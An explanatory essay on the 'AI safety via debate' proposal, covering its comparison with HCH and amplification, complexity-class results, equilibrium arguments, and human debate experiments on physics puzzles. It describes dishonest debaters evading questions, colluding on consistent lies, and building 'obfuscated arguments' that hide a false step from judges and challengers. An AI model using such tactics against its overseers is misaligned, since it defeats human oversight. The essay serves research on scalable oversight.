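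Some tasks need more than one debate. A robot, for example, has to choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so training requires a debate for every action. Even after training, a model might simulate a debate internally to improve its answer.

Even with these reductions, debate depends on human judgement. A developer could instead train a model by having it compete against itself in a simulated world largely unrelated to human goals. This may be unsafe, but the simulation can generate experience much faster than people can answer questions. Irving and colleagues conceded that debate might have difficulty keeping up.

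### The same answer from two procedures

Debate takes far less of the judge's time than a recursive scheme such as HCH, but in theory it can solve about the same problems. In the envelope game, for example, a recursive procedure opens all four envelopes, finds the smaller amount on each table (£3 and £1), and takes the larger of the two, £3. If Alice and Bob both play optimally, they reach the same £3 by opening only one envelope.

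Debate and HCH can answer the same range of questions even for much larger trees, because recursion of polynomial depth and games of polynomial length both define PSPACE. Debate's advantage is therefore that people check less for each question.

However, comparing debate only with HCH can overstate debate's savings, because amplification doesn't expand the whole tree either. For one question at the top of the 10-by-6 tree, the three schemes compare as follows.

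| | HCH | Amplification, as trained | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes people handle | 1,111,111 | 1 | 7 |
| Subanswers people read | 1,111,110 | 10 | 60 |
| Human time | 277,778 hours | 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Who chooses the subquestions | People | A person, or a model imitating one | The proposer |
| Why people accept a subanswer | Others worked it out from the leaves up | The model learned to answer such questions in earlier training | The challenger left it undisputed, or the judge checked it |

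By this count, amplification takes less work than debate. It also gives the model more to learn from, because the person produces a complete answer for it to imitate, while debaters get only a win or a loss at the end of the exchange. Debate takes exponentially less work than HCH, but that gives developers no reason to prefer it to amplification.

Debate requires extra reading, but it lets the judge check a claim all the way down to a leaf of the question tree. In amplification, a false figure for construction costs can pass upwards unnoticed from an earlier round of training. If Bob can find that false figure in a debate, he can follow it down to a point that the judge can look up.

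Both methods also need many training examples at different levels of difficulty, so the work needed for one question doesn't determine which method takes less work overall. Irving and colleagues did not estimate how many human judgements each would take.

### Finding a decomposition, or only checking one

The two methods also require different abilities from people. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them up.

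- **Strong version:** for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or break it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- **Weak version:** for any question with a correct answer, there is some tree that supports it. A person can verify the answer at every leaf. At every other node, the person can verify the answer on the assumption that its subanswers are correct, and never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

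The person has to find the tree in the strong version, but somebody else can supply it in the weak version. The weak version needs its last condition because otherwise Alice could give ten true subanswers, draw a false conclusion from them, and leave Bob with nothing to dispute.

Factoring gives a simple example. Most people wouldn't know where to start if asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If Alice proposes 83 and 97, anyone can check her answer with one multiplication, without knowing how she found it.

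Shah argued that HCH and amplification rely on the strong version, because people choose the subquestions in both. Debate needs only the weak version, so it assumes less about people, but it assumes more about the AI systems, because the debaters must be able to find the whole tree. An honest debater with that ability has a simple strategy. At a leaf, it states the answer and tells the judge to verify it. At any other node, it states the subquestions and their answers, and says that the main answer follows.

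He added that the strong version might follow from the weak one, depending on how much computation is available. A person who can recognise a good tree could search through possible trees until one works. Factoring 8,051 this way only requires trying the 24 primes below 90, but a number with hundreds of digits has far too many candidates. An ideal HCH with unlimited copies of a person could split up that search, though a team with a budget could not.

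Even the weak version assumes a lot. If all the evidence about an event has disappeared, there may be a true answer that no tree can support, and the best answer a debater can defend is that nobody knows. The tree also has to be shallow enough for the debate to reach a leaf before time runs out.

### When there are too many subquestions

Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that debate can work even when people can check a good subquestion but can't reliably think of one, for instance because thousands of subquestions might be relevant.

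Their example is again choosing the best place for a vacation. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough, so the debate has depth two whether there are ten destinations or 1,024.

Amplification, in its usual form, has to build the answer from comparisons. A person who can compare only two places at a time splits the list in half, asks for the best place in each half, and compares the two. The splitting repeats until each group contains one destination. For 1,024 destinations, this tree has ten levels and 1,023 comparisons, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. The person could try to save time by asking for Alaska's strongest rival, but finding that rival is as hard as the original question.

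The debate avoids the extra work created by the question tree's width as well as its depth. In prime counting, Alice has to state a number for each half. Here, her opening answer implies a claim about each of the 1,023 rivals, and Bob can dispute any of these claims by naming the place. The judge reads one claim per turn instead of q subanswers per level.

Irving and colleagues conceded that amplification could gain the same advantage. They divide amplification into an Answerer that answers questions, a Questioner that proposes subquestions, and a Checker that combines the subanswers. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner usually learns to imitate the subquestions people ask, so it can't be much better than people at choosing them.

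Debate loses its advantage if developers instead train the Questioner to compete with the Answerer, rewarding it for subquestions that help the Checker find inconsistencies. If the Answerer says Alaska, the Questioner asks whether Bali is better. That one comparison is enough to expose the mistake, so the Answerer learns to name the best destination.

Ordinary amplification works only if lying is harder than exposing the lie with questions a person would think to ask. A competitive Questioner also removes this dependence on human skill at asking questions. But the Questioner now has to know that Bali is better, just as Bob does, and if it can't find the better destination, the Checker may accept the wrong answer. Both methods can save work by having an opponent choose the subquestion.

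### Hubinger's list of complexity classes

In July 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other supervision methods. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he placed debate and ordinary amplification in the same complexity class, PSPACE. On 22 July he published a correction, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which moved amplification and two related methods up to EXP, the exponential-time class.

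| Method | Original list | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

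NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. R contains every yes-or-no problem that some computer program can always solve, given enough time and memory.

Several of the methods are variations on amplification. In the approval-based version, a person scores the model's answers against the answer they would give with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, one model learns to predict a person's assisted evaluations, and developers use its predictions to train another. Market making trains a model to predict what a person will conclude, while a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent.

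"Weak" and "strong" mean something different here than they do in Shah's usage. In weak HCH, people exchange ordinary text, which has to be short enough to read. In strong HCH, a message can also contain a pointer to a text of any length, so a person can pass on a huge document after reading only the relevant part.

Hubinger defines success leniently for all of these methods. He assumes that a person can reliably solve any problem in P but nothing harder, that the person can consult the model during training, and that the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow some polynomial-time procedure under which any optimal model gives the right answer. The person may be unable to verify that answer and trusts it only because the model is optimal. The classes are only lower bounds on what each method can access, so a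 new proof can raise them, as the correction did.

One reader objected that no physical machine could solve the hardest of these problems, so no real model would be optimal in Hubinger's sense, and safety arguments based on optimal models might not apply to real ones. Another replied that knowing a method works in the ideal case is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy gives some reason to trust the algorithm. On either view, the list is a poor guide to how well a trained model would perform.

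HCH's apparent advantage over debate after the correction comes from much deeper trees. In Hubinger's first proof, every question included the entire memory of a running program, so the program could use only a polynomial amount of memory. In the new proof, each question concerns one small part of the memory at one step.

To find out what the program is doing at step 1,000, a person asks what it was doing at step 999 and which symbols were just to the left and right of the one it was reading. The person then applies the program's rule for one step. The person can find the contents of any other part of the memory by asking similar questions. These questions stay short even when the run is very long, because a step number as high as 2<sup>100</sup> has only 31 digits.

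But each question refers back just one step, so the chain from step 2<sup>100</sup> to the start of the program is 2<sup>100</sup> levels deep. Splitting the run in half, as in the 2018 debates, would avoid the long chain, but Alice would have to state the program's entire memory at the halfway point, which may be far too large to write down.

If HCH is limited to polynomially many levels, it can again solve only the problems in PSPACE, the same class as debate. Alice and Bob could also use Hubinger's subquestions, since a false claim about one step of the program requires a false claim about the step before. Bob would dispute one claim at a time back to the program's start, which could take as many as 2<sup>100</sup> rounds.

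## 2018 to 2020: Whether the saving depends on honest play being an equilibrium

The judge saves work by trusting Bob, the challenger, to dispute the right subanswers. If Bob overlooks a false one, the judge saves just as much time but accepts a wrong answer. The saving is therefore only worth having if the debaters play well. Three different claims about their play are easy to confuse:

- The side with the correct answer has a strategy that beats every opponent.
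- Both debaters are honest in every equilibrium.
- Training reaches an honest equilibrium.

A winning strategy can exist even if some equilibria are dishonest, and an honest equilibrium can exist even if training never finds it.

### A debater who is bound to lose

The 2018 theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE, with a suitable judge who makes no mistakes, the debater defending the correct answer can force a win. That debater therefore wins in every equilibrium, because each player's expected payoff in a two-player zero-sum game is the same in all equilibria. But the theorem doesn't show that both debaters tell the truth during the debate.

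Suppose Alice has already claimed that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six, and Bob plays perfectly. She loses whether she splits her total into 4 and 3, splits it into 5 and 2, or admits the mistake, so she has no reason to choose honesty. Lying by Alice and perfect play by Bob therefore form an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. If Bob might make a mistake, Alice has a reason to keep lying, because she might then win, whereas she would still lose by admitting the mistake.

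Irving and colleagues considered two changes that would weaken this temptation. A different agent could take each turn, so a later speaker would gain nothing by defending an earlier one's lie. The judge would then have to assess individual statements, which may be much harder than picking a winner. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. Alternatively, the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss. A debater who is behind would then have less reason to gamble on a misleading claim that usually makes its position worse.

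Whether honest play is an equilibrium also depends on the rules for opening answers. If the second debater must give a different answer from the first, a very good first answer leaves the second debater only worse ones to defend. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski pointed out that even if developers had a tool that could detect deliberate lying inside a model, they couldn't simply penalise every lie it found, because the game would require one debater to lie. Shah replied that developers could still use the first debater's answer, and that he would expect both debaters to be honest if they answered at the same time.

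### A judge who runs out of patience

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey set a stricter test in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer, whatever the world is like, and they ask which debates meet this standard.

Kovařík and Carey study a simple game modelled on the experiment with handwritten digits. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters see the whole list and choose their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing features, up to N each. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is, updates correctly on the revealed features, and estimates the quantity. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. An opponent could point out a lie about a feature and the judge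 could check it, so Kovařík and Carey leave such lies out and let debaters mislead only by choosing which features to reveal.

For example, suppose there are four switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is what fraction are on. Three are on, so the correct answer is 0.75. If each debater may reveal one switch, the one who wants a high estimate reveals a switch that is on, and the other reveals the one that is off. The judge counts each of the two unseen switches as half on and estimates 0.5, so a debater who answered 0.5 beats one who gave the correct answer.

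| Features each debater may reveal | Judge's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each debater has two turns. The debater who wants a low estimate uses its first turn to reveal the switch that is off, and then has nothing useful left to reveal. It wastes its second turn on an irrelevant feature, and one of the switches that are on stays hidden.

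Kovařík and Carey prove that when each debater has N turns, the game is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. Their proof covers the four-switch example only if each debater has at least four turns, although three are enough in this case.

In the one-turn game, the false answer wins even when both debaters play perfectly. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, but it shows how much that result depends on having enough turns and a judge suited to the problem. Unlike prime counting, the switch game also has no subanswers for an opponent to dispute, and a debater who answers 0.5 never commits to a claim about any single switch.

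### How much one path is worth

Even with good rules, real debaters make mistakes. Irving and colleagues say a single path is evidence about the whole tree only if strong opponents chose it. In their comparison to Go, one game between strong players is evidence about which first move was best, although the full answer depends on every possible game. A game between beginners would be much weaker evidence.

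This evidence weakens quickly as the number of levels grows. Suppose Alice's answer is false. Then at least one of her subanswers is false at every level Bob reaches by choosing correctly, and he picks a false one with probability p, independently at each level. One wrong choice lets Alice tell the truth from then on and win, so Bob exposes the lie over d levels with probability p<sup>d</sup>.

In a tree of depth 6, a challenger who picks correctly nine times out of ten at each level exposes the lie with probability 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53, so nearly half of all lies succeed. If one subanswer in ten is false and Bob chooses at random, his chance of exposing the lie is one in a million. The table gives the chances for four trees with about a million leaves each, assuming one false subanswer at each level.

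| Width | Depth | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The narrow tree requires the least reading from the judge but the most correct choices from Bob. The comparison is a little unfair to narrow trees because it holds p fixed, although finding one false subanswer among two is presumably easier than finding one among 1,000. Random choice does equally badly in every tree, since its chance of success is one divided by the number of leaves.

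The judge should learn more from Alice's win when p is higher. Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's answer is equally likely to be true or false, and a true answer always wins. In the tree of depth 6, a win against a challenger with p = 0.99 reduces the chance that her answer is false from 50% to about 6%. With p = 0.9, it falls only to 32%. Against a challenger who chooses at random, it stays at almost exactly 50%, so the judge has learned almost nothing after an hour and 45 minutes.

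Repeating the debate helps if the challenger is fairly good. With p = 0.9, at least one of five debates would expose the lie about 98% of the time, and the judge would check only 35 nodes. This assumes that Bob's mistakes are independent across debates, but copies of the same model may well overlook the same false subanswer every time.

With random choices, it takes a million debates on average to expose the lie once, and about three million to have a 95% chance of doing so. Each debate checks seven nodes, so a million debates require seven million checks, while answering the whole tree requires only 1,111,111. In general, random choices need about q<sup>d</sup> debates, as many as the tree has leaves, so the judge would do less work by answering the whole tree.

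The exponential saving therefore requires a challenger who can find the false branch, and human debaters soon met arguments in which nobody could.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope, but do not prove, that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that self-play will bring training close to such an equilibrium and keep it there.

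To expose 95% of lies in a tree of depth 6, Bob needs p, his chance of choosing correctly at each level, to be about 99.1%. At depth 20, he needs about 99.7%. Honest play therefore needs more than a small advantage over lying at each step.

The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Training one model to play both sides meets this requirement. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to detect, but Bob would still have to convince the judge.

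No practical system will play perfectly, so the behaviour of nearly perfect debaters matters more. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't try to mislead anyone. They admit that this is "far from a solid argument." They expect much to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge rewards debaters for making better arguments and how much for exposing flaws.

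Irving and colleagues also worried that training could cycle, and they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle down. In such a cycle, both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. In the earlier calculation, this means that honest play by Alice could cause Bob's p to fall. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by making each debater face opponents saved from earlier stages of training. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used a pool of past opponents, but later versions did well without one.

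Developers can detect one kind of failure by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judges are still switching sides during the last few statements, the debate has ended too early or isn't working.

Developers can't simply reward both debaters when both are honest, because they have no independent way to measure honesty, which is why they wanted debate. Irving and colleagues feared that two debaters with a shared reward would agree on consistent lies. Kovařík also argued, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, that debate needs to be zero-sum. In an example that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater mentions the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose.

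### What the judge can verify without trusting the players

A cautious judge could refuse to assume optimal play and accept only what they can verify. Hubinger notes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that debate can then solve only problems in NP. The judge can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, regardless of whether the speaker is honest or how well anyone played. After a debate over a count of primes, by contrast, the judge has tested only one number and must assume that Bob would have disputed any false count.

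One reader of Hubinger's post compared debate with interactive proofs, in which a single powerful prover tries to convince a judge with limited computing power. Interactive proofs can also settle any question in PSPACE, but without an opponent. The judge asks random questions, and a false claim almost certainly fails whatever the prover does. This guarantee is much better than debate's, but the standard method requires the judge to translate an exact computation into polynomial equations. Nobody knows how to do that for a person's judgement about which transit system a city should build.

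### Demski's objections

In December 2020, Demski objected to trusting undisputed claims mainly because many of them are false at the start of training. The trust is justified once the debaters have reached an honest equilibrium, but training has to get them there first. He wanted the judge to be able to give an honest opinion at every stage.

Demski distinguished two meanings of an honest statement, one that has no good immediate objection and one that survives an entire debate. Training could plausibly establish the first, weaker property step by step, because a single reply exposes each lapse. Establishing the stronger one requires every later turn of the debate to be reliable already. A judge who can count only on the weaker property can accept a proposed delivery route, since one false distance is enough to refute it, but not a claim about a tree with a million leaves. Demski therefore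 thought NP was the safer analogy.

To show how later turns can correct a judge, he imagines one who approves any delivery route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" and forgets to check the distances. If the opponent points out the omission, the judge checks them.

Another commenter thought Demski was conceding too much. If the judge can't trust claims lower in the tree, presumably a fair share of them are false, and a few false claims are enough to spoil the answer at the root, so developers might need an exponential number of debates to get one good answer. Demski replied that he was claiming success only for problems with short explanations. For harder ones, the judge would consult a frozen version of the debaters that was already reliable on easier questions.

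### Plus one and minus two

Demski also proposed a different way of scoring debates. The judge assesses each statement as it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing objection to the previous statement, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no points. The debate has some chance of ending after each turn.

In his example, a user asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's health-conscious colleagues would eat few of the donuts. The judge changes sides, the second AI concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second AI had expected that reply,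 it would have done better to concede at once and finish on 0.

The penalty of 2 points is meant to stop a losing debater from arguing forever. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and an honest opponent will refute any lie if it gets the chance. A lie that convinces the judge earns 1 point, and 90% of the time the opponent then refutes it. If the penalty for being refuted is 1 point, the liar gains 0.1 points on average, so it should keep lying in the hope of having the last word. If the penalty is 2 points, the liar loses 0.8 points on average and should concede.

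Demski acknowledged that honesty might not be the only equilibrium. If every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the judge, then an honest argument is as vulnerable to rebuttal as a dishonest one. A debater facing an unknown opponent might resign as early as possible to avoid losing points.

### Shah's replies

Shah argued that the ordinary zero-sum game already has an honest equilibrium if the correct answer has a finite tree that the judge can check at every node. Whichever subanswer the opponent disputes, the debate moves one level closer to a leaf, where the judge rules for the honest player. If both debaters answer simultaneously, an honest debater wins at least half the time, which is the most anyone can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

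Demski answered that the opponent might not dispute any of the subanswers. In his example, one player says that 2 + 2 is 4 and gives a short proof. The second says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If asked about 2 + 3, the second player can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each step follows from the next, but the chain never ends. The judge would notice this with such small sums, but on a harder question the chain could outlast the debate. Shah preferred rules that force each debater to respond to the other's claims. If that wasn't enough, the judge could follow both players' arguments, which would take twice the work.

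He also found a serious problem with the new scoring. Suppose the first player lies. The second has an honest objection worth 1 point, but if the first player is likely to find a convincing false reply, objecting will probably lose the second player 2 points. The second player therefore concedes, and the lie stands. In the zero-sum game, conceding means losing, so the second player would object.

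Shah's most general point was that no scoring rule can help if every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply. The debaters then see only that every statement has a reply, so nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones, and honesty can be an equilibrium but not the only one.

Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule. He also conceded that its supposed advantage depends on assumptions under which debate looks doomed anyway. Shah conceded a separate point, that Demski's assumptions don't imply the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

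By the end, Demski's case for debate no longer depended on the equilibrium. Even if a convincing lie always exists, the debaters might find honest arguments more easily during training. Once a model had become honest, lying would not be rewarded unless the model learned to lie well in one small update. Shah agreed that someone could argue for debate this way. Demski thought it would be difficult to become confident in the assumptions, and said that spelling them out had made him trust debate somewhat less. His doubt seems right, because how easily a model finds lies depends on the model and its training, which a proof about optimal play doesn't describe.

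### Can any machine play the equilibrium?

The objection raised under Hubinger's post, that no physical machine could be optimal, also applies to equilibrium play. If P and PSPACE differ, and nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, then no real debater can play the equilibrium that the safety arguments describe.

One reply disputed the premise that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. In these proofs, P stands for what a human judge can do, so the premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary computers do run algorithms for problems outside P. These algorithms become impractically slow as the problems grow, but small cases can be manageable.

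A further reply accepted that arguments about equilibrium may not carry over to real models, and concluded that developers need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium. This seems the best answer. A debater only has to find the false subanswers in the debates it actually takes part in, not solve every problem in PSPACE, and developers can try to measure how often it succeeds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, later disputed what the 2018 framework assumes about the honest strategy.

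### The same assumption in amplification

The result of HCH doesn't depend on a challenger finding the right branch, because people answer every question. It still depends on people dividing the questions well and combining the answers correctly.

Amplification needs a matching assumption. Hubinger's proofs assume that the trained model is optimal, meaning that it answers every question exactly as a person would with the model's help. If it isn't optimal, its mistakes can pass from one round of training to the next, and the person can't rely on the ten subanswers without checking how they were produced.

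Debate depends on a challenger that can find errors, but the challenger can lose this skill once it has nothing to object to. Amplification avoids this problem because it has no challenger. It depends instead on training that leaves no errors that matter, and its basic form has no agent that looks for false subanswers.

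## 2019 to 2020: Human debates in which the false branch could not be found

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing whether a challenger could find the false branch in practice, using human experts in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If a customer who knows no physics pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist can earn as much for a lazy wrong answer as for a careful right one. Rules that reward a human expert for honesty might also work for training a model that knows more than its judges.

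### Physics puzzles for people who don't know physics

In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, but judges often got such questions wrong. The team dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why.

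At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. The team then tried more capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but they still didn't reliably pick the right answer.

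A small statistical improvement over a baseline wouldn't have shown that the rules gave honesty a systematic advantage, so Barnes and colleagues set a stricter target. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

Later judges came from Positly, another recruitment site. To pass a screening test, they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for more debaters in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, offering $30 an hour to people willing to train for the honest side. If the rules held up, Barnes planned to involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

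### Making the debaters stay on one claim

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters mainly evaded questions. One was asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had an uneven density, and pretended not to understand, then asked a new question. The judge soon lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also tried to choose how to break down the problem, because a series of true claims within a misleading framework can lead to a false answer.

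The team responded with explicit rules for choosing which branch to debate. In each round, both debaters state their positions at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether. They then object to each other's arguments. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop the rest. When they reach the maximum depth or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

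For example, a dispute over whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 might narrow to whether there are one or two between 5 and 10. Changing the subject won't help Alice, because her answer to the smaller question now decides the original one.

The rules also need to specify who picks the branch. In early trials, the team let the dishonest debater pick, to see whether the honest debater could still win. Another option was to choose at random between the two debaters' preferred branches. But a dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever its branch was chosen, and the debate might never reach a leaf.

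In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later rule that makes debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one debater is willing to do so, that debater picks the branch. If both are, a randomly selected debater picks it, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points at several levels and recover them by winning at the bottom of the tree. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps giving up points without ever reaching a mistake.

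Another rule adds a branch to every round for the question of which main answer is better, given all the claims made so far. Bob can then dispute a false conclusion that Alice draws from true claims.

### Questioning a debater who doesn't know the path

Short statements leave room for ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg in a tub, with air inside the iceberg, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't.

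The dishonest debater talked about the ice alone if the honest one disputed the increase, and included the air if the honest one disputed the overflow.

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because the tree of possible debates is too large. The team instead introduced cross-examination. Whenever a model makes a statement, the developers save a copy of the model. Its opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about what has happened since or which branch the opponent wants to dispute.

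Suppose Bob asks several saved copies of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they say it doesn't, he disputes the claim that greater displacement leads to overflow. If they say it does, he disputes the claim that displacement increases. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination therefore helps Bob choose a branch by fixing what each claim means first. Most of it happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

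In theory, cross-examination raises debate's limit from PSPACE to NEXP, which is where Hubinger lists it. In the 2018 halving procedure, if the program's memory at the halfway point is too large for the judge to read, Alice can only describe it vaguely, and she can then adjust the details to suit whichever half Bob disputes. Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate about one bit of memory at one step. If they answer consistently, she has in effect committed herself to the whole run, and Bob can follow the error to a single step that involves only a few bits.

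The team couldn't save copies of human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, after an unexpected answer, the debaters went back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

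Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination might leave the game without an equilibrium. A dishonest debater does best when its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies all give the same ones. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. Training might therefore be unstable even if cross-examination works well in human debates.

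### When Bob doesn't know which claim is false

All of these rules help a challenger who knows where the error is, but in one debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes, the honest side couldn't find it. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

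The judge could have compared the two arguments as wholes and perhaps preferred the one about perpetual motion. But the team wanted small claims to decide debates, because judges are unlikely to weigh two large arguments well in a field they don't understand.

A counting problem in *Writeup* shows how an error can become hard to follow. In the 2018 prime-counting debate, Bob knows the exact count for every range. Here, both debaters know the total for one large range but can only estimate the counts for its parts unless those parts are small enough to count exactly. Alice overstates the total by 8. She estimates the two halves, then raises both estimates equally until they add up to her total, so each half is about 4 too high. Bob's estimates are too rough to reveal errors this small.

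After three levels, the excess is down to about 1, and only one of the next two halves can contain it. If the debate has ten levels in all, about 8 of the 1,024 smallest ranges contain an error, so Bob has roughly a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose. They call the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that at least one step must be false, but neither knows which. The argument is also too large for them to find the false step by searching at random.

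### One example, followed to the bottom

The simplest example in *Debate update* concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Bob uses such a test to show that RSA-2048 has smaller factors. Alice says it has none. She chooses a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could repeat the process to find the factors, which is far too hard.

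In the earlier example of 8,051, whose factors are 83 and 97, suppose both debaters know the number isn't prime but can't work out its factors. Alice claims that none of the 24 primes below 90 divides it.

| Alice's claim | How she divides it | False part |
|---|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 89 | None from 2 to 37, none from 41 to 89 | 41 to 89 |
| No factor from 41 to 89 | None from 41 to 61, none from 67 to 89 | 67 to 89 |
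| No factor from 67 to 89 | None from 67 to 73, none from 79 to 89 | 79 to 89 |
| No factor from 79 to 89 | Not 79, not 83, not 89 | 83 |

Bob has to guess correctly three times between two ranges and once among three primes, so his chance of reaching 83 is 1 in 24. For RSA-2048, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times, and his chance would be below 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. Barnes explained to Filan that a challenger with no idea where the flaw is does no better than choosing a branch at random, at least when every step must hold for the argument to succeed.

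The problem doesn't depend on factoring. Alice can start from any false answer F and choose a relevant claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. It is the first step if A is false and the second if A is true, because a true claim can't imply a false one. Neither debater knows which step is false.

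Alice can defend each step the same way, by introducing another uncertain claim. After two levels there are four claims, and after ten there are 1,024, but only one is false in each case. Each claim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say.

Barnes and Christiano write that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than checking every node.

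The evidence is suggestive but informal. The team didn't systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they had "eyeballed" the arguments, and she called the work "really not very solid." She wanted someone to test whether people can distinguish these arguments from honest ones. But failing to reproduce the problem with people might not rule it out, because models trained to debate could become much better at constructing obfuscated arguments.

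### Why an honest objection isn't enough

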